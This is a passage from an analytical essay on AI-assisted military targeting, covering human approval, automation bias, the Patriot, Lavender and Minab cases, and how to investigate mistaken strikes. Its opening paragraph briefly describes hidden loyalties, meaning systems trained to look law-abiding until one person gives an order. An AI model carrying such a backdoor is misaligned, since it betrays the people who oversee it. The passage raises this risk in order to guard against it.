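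None of this would stop a plotter who controlled the software. Whoever can update a fleet of drones can delete the rule that makes them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn of hidden loyalties, where somebody trains a system to appear law-abiding until a particular person gives it an order. To guard against that, an army would need several independent organisations to inspect and approve every update. Otherwise a plotter would need to win over only the few engineers who maintain a brigade's drones, where previously he had to win over the brigade itself.

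## Keeping human approval real

Requiring two signatures for an override protects nobody if both people sign without reading. The same weakness affects everyday targeting, where software proposes targets and an officer approves them. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that this officer can become "ornamental", reassuring outsiders without influencing what the army attacks.

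### What an approver needs

Approving a target is a real decision only if the officer has the time, training and information from outside the software needed to find a reason to refuse, and is free to refuse. Each of these conditions leaves evidence that an auditor can look for.

| What the approver needs | What it means in practice | How its absence shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to open the evidence, and the right to ask for more | Approvals seconds apart, as quick for an apartment block as for a lone truck |
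| Independent information | A source the software did not select, such as raw video or a call to a nearby unit | Files that hold only the software's output, and no questions to anyone else |
| Training | Practice on cases where the software is wrong, with feedback | No test scores, or scores that nobody acted on |
| Freedom to refuse | Refusing takes no more effort than approving and does no harm to a career | Approval rates near 100 percent, refusals that superiors reverse, reviewers who lose the post after refusing |

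Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a longer list of requirements by the scholar Elke Schwarz, which also includes a predictable, transparent and adequately tested system. An approver can't supply those qualities herself, so if they are missing, the army should not have given her the software.

Independent information is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. A reviewer can study a file for half an hour and learn only what the software selected. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives the recommended one too much weight, from the "triage trap", in which the commander never sees the alternatives. An approval log lists only what the software proposed, so somebody has to sample the reports that the software discarded to detect this problem.

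The essay blames institutions more than software. If commanders reward speed and the number of targets processed, reviewers learn to treat judgment as a delay.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand targets

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

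Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty at all times, giving it 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, reviewers can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each, but at 5,000 targets they have less than three. Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 42 people working 40-hour weeks. Maintaining 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day would take about 210.

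These averages assume a steady flow and no breaks. If half of the 1,000 targets arrive within four hours, the reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each of those. A commander could instead set how long a proper check must take and let that limit the number of strikes. If a check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers can complete 480 a day, but some real targets will move before a reviewer gets to them.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that reviewers never reject a correct one.

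| | Reviewers catch 80% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong strikes | 10 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 99% |

The careless reviewers cause four times as many wrong strikes, yet the approval rates differ by only three percentage points. Perfect reviewers would approve 95 percent of proposals, but so would a reviewer who rejected 50 at random and caught only two or three of the errors. A rate near 100 percent is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

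A better test is to plant proposals that the army knows are wrong. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. With 20 planted errors, the careful reviewers would catch about 16 and the careless ones about four. The army would need a reliable block to stop planted targets from reaching a weapon. It should also plant valid targets, since a reviewer could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

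A higher volume of proposals can produce more errors and leave reviewers less time to catch them. At 5,000 proposals a day with the same 5 percent error rate, 250 are wrong. If the rush also cuts the share of errors that reviewers catch from 80 percent to 20, 200 wrong strikes go ahead each day instead of ten.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Those catch rates are assumptions, but researchers have begun to measure how people actually respond to such advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They could keep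 their answer or switch.

Participants who received advice switched 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch, at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because much of the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups differed most clearly in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, skill at the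 task and views of AI.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Training may explain this difference, but the study can't show that it does. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI.

Kahn and colleagues found that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They coded 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the civilians' as algorithm aversion, meaning the rejection of correct advice from a machine. Those figures probably exaggerate the distrust because, judging by their number, the trials seem to include all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those where participants were right from the start and had nothing to change.

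Cadets are not yet officers, and recognising an aircraft is simpler than approving a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to the real task by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

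When Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a reader wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The doubt is fair, because no experiment of this kind reproduces a twelve-hour shift, a commander asking for more targets or a friend's recent death.

The aircraft experiments are also limited because the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants reason to stay alert. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who has just seen 500 sound proposals in a row is at greater risk of such errors than any of these volunteers. The experiments undermine the common claim that people will inevitably defer to a machine, but they are much weaker evidence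 about reviewers who work with good software for months.

### Officers who support what they distrust

An officer may doubt a system and approve its use anyway. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, many of them majors, colonels or their naval equivalents. Separate groups read about different uses of military AI and rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Compared with the baseline group, trust was 18.8 percent lower for AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower when humans oversaw those decisions.

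Officers' support for AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight was significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that their services are already planning for.

A second experiment at the same colleges tested what would make officers trust such systems. Each officer rated nine hypothetical systems, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 over none. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable, but a system that accurate can still make many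 wrongful attacks where real targets are rare.

These officers were volunteers from two elite colleges and don't represent the whole US military. They also rated descriptions and didn't approve any targets. But the results suggest that an army can't rely on its officers' scepticism as a safeguard. An officer who distrusts a system but believes her superiors want it used may well keep approving its proposals, so auditors should check whether anyone refuses and what happens to those who do.

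### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies approaching objects and can launch missiles at them, automatically or with a crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three men.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the descending Tornado fitted a definition broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world.

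The Patriot crew got no reply when they queried the Tornado's identification equipment, which answers coded signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was about to hit them.

They also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have let them correct the computer's error. Their battery was operating "autonomously", which here meant without its own link to headquarters, because its communications equipment had not arrived. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. A person approved the launch, but with little time and no independent source of information. A junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament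 that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame.

Allied pilots became afraid of the Patriots. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Aircrews felt more stress whenever they flew within a Patriot's range, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

The Register (2004) reports that on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* traces the launch to a ballistic missile that existed only on the computer's display. Headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" but did not order it to fire. Because the computer was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone knowingly approving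 an attack.

Two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concluded from 35 years' experience with the Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as examples of how an organisation's policies and procedures affect how far people defer to a machine.

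Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, points to an earlier problem, a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. He argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the computer's malfunction. This is compatible with Hawley's account, because the contractors could have narrowed the definition of a hostile missile, and a crew with a link to headquarters might still have caught the error.

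### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. They said the army approved its wide use after a check of a few hundred names found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and one described his role as a "rubber stamp".

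The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with the law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute what happened to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If the army had spent the reported 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people, the checks would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person.

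The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent checks that officers skip under pressure. The review logs would show how long officers spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how often they refused. Without those logs, outsiders have to weigh anonymous testimony against an official denial.

Blame also depends on commanders' instructions. If they told reviewers to accept any name above a certain score, a reviewer who did so was following a policy rather than showing automation bias. This might explain why Israeli personnel were wary of software in an experiment while officers described approving software's suggestions in seconds.

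### The nearest person takes the blame

After a disaster, such a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Their errors were serious, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take control without warning.

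A targeting reviewer is even more exposed to blame, because her signature is on the file. In the worked example, reviewers who catch 20 percent of errors sign approvals for 40 wrong strikes a day. Their army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike, and the experiments on car crashes suggest that the public may blame the machine less when a person also erred.

A reviewer who had raw video and half an hour to check it should answer for ignoring a clear contradiction. To distinguish her from a scapegoat, the record has to show what she could see, how many cases she had that hour and who set the pace. If a colonel ordered 5,000 reviews a day from ten people, the colonel should answer for the errors they had no time to find. The British inquiry into the Tornado took a similar approach. It looked beyond the soldiers who fired and listed eight contributory factors, including the classification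 criteria and the rules of engagement.

### Moving responsibility to the designers

Some people conclude that responsibility should not rest with the last person to give approval. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They consider how it is moving, at what time, and how close it is to known threats. If these cues are systematic enough to guide soldiers, he reasons, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, a tired soldier is unlikely to do better.

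In either case, someone has to weigh the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing an innocent driver. Santoro wants the armed forces to make that tradeoff in advance, through doctrine and system design. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of trying to overrule decisions about single targets. Engineers, buyers and testers would be held accountable using the distinctions that armed forces already draw between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

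The Tornado case supports much of this. Whoever wrote the missile definition had far more time to think than the crew, and a narrower definition might have saved the Tornado.

The main objection is that this weakens the commander's responsibility. Santoro acknowledges that a commander who bombs a school can face consequences. If an engineer, a buyer, a tester and a senior official each hold part of the responsibility, each can blame the others, and none of them is present to call off a strike. ARI instead wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions.

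Santoro's case also applies only to an operator who is under extreme time pressure and knows no more than the system does. The Patriot crew fit that description only because they had no link to headquarters. For planned strikes, an army can often give reviewers hours and a second source, which makes their approval worth keeping. It often can't do so against an incoming missile, and then the people who chose the settings should carry most of the responsibility. In both situations, an army can name the officer who set the balance of errors and still hold the commander who chose to use the system responsible.

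Design also can't settle whether to attack at all. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes only because they couldn't find or reach every target. Shereshevsky warns that software removes this limit. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. Even if every proposal were correct, reviewers who checked only for errors would approve far more destruction than before. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that an enemy might exploit such a rule by moving more fighters among civilians.

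## Investigating a strike that went wrong

Officers who approve hundreds of targets a day will sooner or later approve a wrong one. Investigators then have to find out what the software displayed, what people did with that information and what should change. They can do this only if the army was already keeping the right records when the strike happened.

Inquiries into mistaken strikes have two purposes, which can conflict. Bereaved families and legislators want to know who was at fault, but to prevent the next mistake, an army needs witnesses to speak freely. After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident board collects evidence that lawyers and the public can use. An army could do the same after a mistaken strike, as long as both teams get the same logs and there is a public report as well as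 a confidential one.

### Seven steps and their records

| Step | What investigators do | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the records | Copy everything before anyone updates the software or overwrites the video | Model version and settings, the target database as it stood that day, sensor feeds, staff messages |
| Reconstruct events | Work out what each person saw and did, minute by minute | Inputs, recommendation, confidence score, approver's name, evidence opened, time taken |
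| Separate the faults | Test data, software, procedure and judgment one at a time | Date and source of the data, test reports, rules in force, warnings displayed |
| Assign responsibility | Compare what people did with what their posts required | Who held each post, their training and workload, earlier incident reports |
| Publish | Release the findings with as few deletions as secrecy allows | A public version, with a reason for each deletion |
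| Compensate | Identify the victims and pay survivors and families | Names of the dead and injured, damage, family contacts |
| Correct | Fix the fault everywhere it occurs and test the fix | Each change, the officer responsible for it, the deadline, the test results |

Software makes the first step urgent because a supplier can update a targeting program overnight. If the supplier deletes the old version, nobody can check what it would have recommended the day before, even if they know the version number. Programs built on language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the army has to save the original answer.

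Investigators can separate the faults by replaying the case and changing one thing at a time. Suppose software recommended striking a warehouse that turned out to be a clinic. The investigators rerun the software with correct data, and if it no longer recommends the strike, bad data helped to cause it. They then restore the bad data and ask whether the software should have flagged it, perhaps because the entry for the building was eight years old. Next they check whether the required procedure would have caught the error if staff had followed it. Finally, they give the original file to several experienced officers who don't know what happened. If most of them approve the strike, it is hard to blame the judgment of the person who approved it.

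These tests may reveal more than one fault. If fresh data and a proper check would each have prevented the strike, it happened only because both were missing, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the deaths the software caused.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. People chose the target and aimed the missiles, and software at most helped them choose, so this was a case of decision support and not an attack by an autonomous weapon. How much AI contributed is disputed.

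The airstrikes began at 9:45 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and by 10 staff were reportedly asking parents to collect their children, according to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026). The school was hit within the hour. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit.

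The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US forces, still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, reportedly turned that entry into coordinates without checking whether it was current. The school was easy to find, and Reuters came across it in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

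Counts of the dead differ. The conflict research group Airwars spent months checking public sources and identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156. Minab's prosecutor also gave a figure of 156, which Shalev (2026) says in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* included 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers.

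Other totals are higher. A July letter from UN human rights experts, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), refers to at least 168 dead. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Since 168 is the total in the letter but the number of children in the Egypt Independent report, somebody may have confused the two. The Airwars count is the most dependable because others can check each name, but it may still be too low if some victims do not appear in public sources.

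### Data, software, procedure and judgment

The old entry in the DIA's records is the best-documented fault. The Decoder reported that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. It describes flaws in the DIA's target databases and a delayed move from one database to another. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators also looked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images of possible targets.

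The role of the Maven Smart System is harder to establish. During the Iran campaign, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Even if the software did all of this correctly, a missile could still hit a school that was on the target list.

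Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and officials have called an AI error unlikely. They may be right, but the Pentagon is expanding its use of such software and has an interest in protecting its reputation. An essay in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets matters more than whether that process included AI. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool took in the old classification without checking it and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". In that case, the software would have made an existing error harder to notice.

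Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognises objects in images. The known error at Minab was an outdated label in a database. Better image recognition would have corrected that error only if somebody had used it to check the label.

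Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is correct, the software worked as intended, and the main faults were in procedure and judgment.

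Investigators could settle much of this from the platform's logs. They would need to know whether an alert appeared on the school's file, who dismissed it and how long that person had spent on the file. They would also need to know how many other alerts appeared that week, because people stop reading warnings that appear on almost everything.

Workload matters too, but it can be a poor excuse for missed checks. Suppose a platform flags 600 of 1,000 planned targets as overdue for a check, and each check takes 20 minutes. Twenty analysts could finish the 200 hours of work in ten hours each. That is a lot to ask during a battle, but attackers who choose when a war starts can allow time for it beforehand.

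### The staff who might have checked

The Pentagon used to have more people whose job was to find such errors. The Public's Radio notes that Congress created an office there to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan for specialists to advise commanders on where civilians lived and worked, study past misidentifications and challenge the assumptions behind a strike.

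The Pentagon under Pete Hegseth moved to close this programme in early 2025, about a year before the war, and later reports described deep cuts to its staff. Congress had written the programme's research centre into law, so the department could shrink the centre but not lawfully abolish it.

The school's fence, playground and public entrances were visible in commercial satellite images, so the missing staff would have had a good chance of saving it, though nobody can show that they would have. An inquiry should therefore establish who was supposed to look for schools near the naval base after the cuts. If nobody was, the officials who removed those posts are partly responsible, even though they knew nothing about Minab.

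Elected leaders are entitled to cut such an office against military advice, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. Voters can judge that decision only if they learn its consequences.

### Excusable mistake or failure to verify

A school in use is a civilian object, and the law of war forbids attacking it. American practice allows for an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. So the legal dispute is about whether anyone had a reasonable basis for that belief.

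An officer at Central Command could say in their own defence that the DIA was responsible for its own data and that staff can't re-investigate every building before a large operation. According to the New York Times account, staff sometimes don't verify information in the first days of a war. A military lawyer who reviewed the file would have seen the same wrong classification.

Just Security answers that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and that this responsibility doesn't end with the DIA. Open sources had shown for about a decade that the building was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On the public evidence, this is the stronger argument. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes decided to fire about four minutes after learning of a possible threat, whereas the planners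 of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building.

The organisation's failure to verify the entry doesn't prove that any particular officer was negligent. A planner who had good reason to think that others had checked it may have acted reasonably, but one who dismissed an alert about it almost certainly did not.

It is more contested whether anyone committed a war crime. In September 2026 the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission's standard of proof is much lower than a criminal court's, and it acknowledged that the United States had neither answered the mission's requests for information nor fully disclosed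 its own findings.

Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, although it says both the United States and Israel undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict.

The mission called the strike "indiscriminate", a word that usually describes attacks that nobody aims at a specific military target, such as rockets fired into a city. The missiles at Minab apparently hit the building that somebody had selected. The label fits only if "indiscriminate" also covers firing precisely at a building without properly checking what it is. That would be a sensible rule when missiles are accurate and databases are old, but a criminal court might not accept it.

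A Just Security essay argues that prosecutors probably could not prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge and nobody in the targeting process seems to have known that the building was a school. The United States is not a party to that treaty. The essay also argues that command responsibility is unlikely to apply. It relies on the stricter test for civilian superiors, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime by a subordinate even under the test for military commanders.

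A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. Negligence is enough, so they would not have to prove that the service member intended to hit a school.

Article 92 covers only people in uniform, according to Just Security, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged. An agency can still discipline its civilian employees. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Three people died. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

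If people launched all three missiles together, nobody may have had a chance to stop the second and third. If somebody saw images of the first impact and allowed the attack to continue, that person made a new decision with better information. Launch times, missile instructions and any video from the area would show which happened.

### An inquiry without a published report

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not sure who was responsible, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. Within two weeks of the strike, newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike.

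The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately, according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted the findings released.

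The Pentagon's plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections became public in October (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December, more than nine months after the strike.

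An official defended the earlier delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is a good reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't explain why a nearly finished report should wait for an election.

Legal conclusions take time, and Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law can't give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. But the Pentagon could have released the basic facts first and left the question of fault for later. In March it could probably have confirmed that the missile was American, the building was a school and the target data was old.

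The delay also affects compensation. Governments can pay victims' families without admitting legal liability, as the United States did eight years after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. Within months of the Belgrade bombing, it agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The Airwars list could be a starting point for identifying the Minab families, but someone in government first has to decide that they should be compensated.

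### Correcting the database

Analysts need to start correcting the target list before the final report is finished, because other entries may have the same fault. They could begin by listing every fixed target whose classification nobody has checked for several years, then compare each with recent images and public maps. They should suspend the entry for any site that might now be a school, clinic or home until a named person has confirmed what the site is.

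Some targeting experts want software to automatically check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review, The Decoder reports. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative to use more AI agents. It is unclear what Central Command has changed in its own procedures.

A map check would probably have flagged the school at Minab, but another warning might have made no difference if, as CNN's sources say, staff ignored warnings the platform had already issued. A stricter design would keep a target with an unresolved warning out of the strike plan unless a named officer signed an explanation. Investigators could later find that signature in minutes. A central repository of incidents, which senators have proposed, could also help other commands learn from the strike.

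### Kabul, August 2021

The Pentagon investigated an earlier mistake much faster. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack and destroyed the car with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

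General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially called the attack a "righteous strike". New York Times reporters then traced Ahmadi's movements through security-camera footage and interviews with colleagues. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the Pentagon admitted that everyone killed was a civilian.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings in November. He found no violation of the law of war, and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Analysts already suspected the driver, so they interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. He recommended putting someone in the room to challenge the team's assumptions.

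In December Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody. The New York Times's archive of military assessments includes cases with similar outcomes. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The object was a child. The New York Times reports that neither this case nor the others it describes led to a finding of wrongdoing.

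The case for leniency was stronger in Kabul than it is for Minab. The team feared an imminent attack and was following a moving car, and Said found no single act of negligence that explained the deaths. But the team had eight hours to test its suspicions, and families could reasonably object that the military had divided the blame among so many people that nobody faced any consequences.

Not punishing the team made sense if the armed forces learned from the mistake. Austin's civilian-protection plan of August 2022 was partly a response to the Kabul strike, and its specialists were meant to challenge assumptions of this kind. When the Pentagon cut that programme, it weakened the main justification for not punishing anyone.

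### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

A Russian AI-guided drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Ukrainian investigators have the wreck and its readable computer module, but they can't question the people who launched the drone or obtain their orders.

Investigators can still complete part of an inquiry. If they recovered a working copy of the model, they could test it on pictures of the petrol station to see whether it identifies the propane tanks and people nearby. They could also test whether the weapon's navigation software accounts for buildings in its path. These tests might show whether the weapon failed to recognise the target or failed to fly safely towards it.

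Investigators can't tell from the wreck whether Russian testers had warned that the drone flew into buildings, or whether an officer read the warning. Ukraine can attribute the drone to the Russian state, but has little chance of identifying the responsible officer unless someone defects, leaks documents or is captured.

The UN mission had a similar problem with Minab. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports. They could study the missile fragments, videos and satellite images, but not the target file or the log of who approved it. The US government holds those records, and Congress has the power to demand them. Ukraine has no similar way to get the Russian files, so it needs to preserve the module and its code for any future court. The next drone may provide less evidence, since its makers can hide the code just by encrypting it.

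## Control by elected governments and legislatures

The power to demand files helps legislators only if they know which files to ask for and can understand them. Elected leaders have always depended on soldiers who know more about war than they do. Peter Feaver, who popularized the idea that civilians have a "right to be wrong", also developed a theory of how civilians keep control despite knowing less.

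### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver borrows the economists' model of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, knows less about roofs than he does and can't watch him all day, and he may want to cut corners. Elected civilians have a similar problem with their generals. They delegate the fighting, monitor what they can, and punish officers who don't do what they asked.

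In Feaver's terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences. A general who dislikes a planned intervention might shirk by exaggerating the number of troops it requires, leaking the plan to a newspaper or carrying it out slowly. In October 1992 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in the New York Times against limited intervention in Bosnia, and critics thought he had overstepped.

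A simplified version of the model treats the officer's choice as a calculation. Let *G* be what an officer gains by shirking, *C* the cost of being punished, and *p* the chance that civilians find out and punish. The officer works if:

*pC* > *G*

If an officer would lose four times as much from punishment as he would gain from shirking, the chance of punishment has to exceed one in four to deter him. Civilians can raise that chance by sending auditors or demanding reports, and can make punishment more severe by dismissing people. They can also reduce the gain from shirking by promoting officers who share their aims. Close monitoring takes time and causes resentment, so civilians have to decide how much is worthwhile. Feaver used the theory to explain why relations between American civilians and officers worsened after the Cold War. The two sides' preferences had moved apart, and officers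 had less reason to expect punishment.

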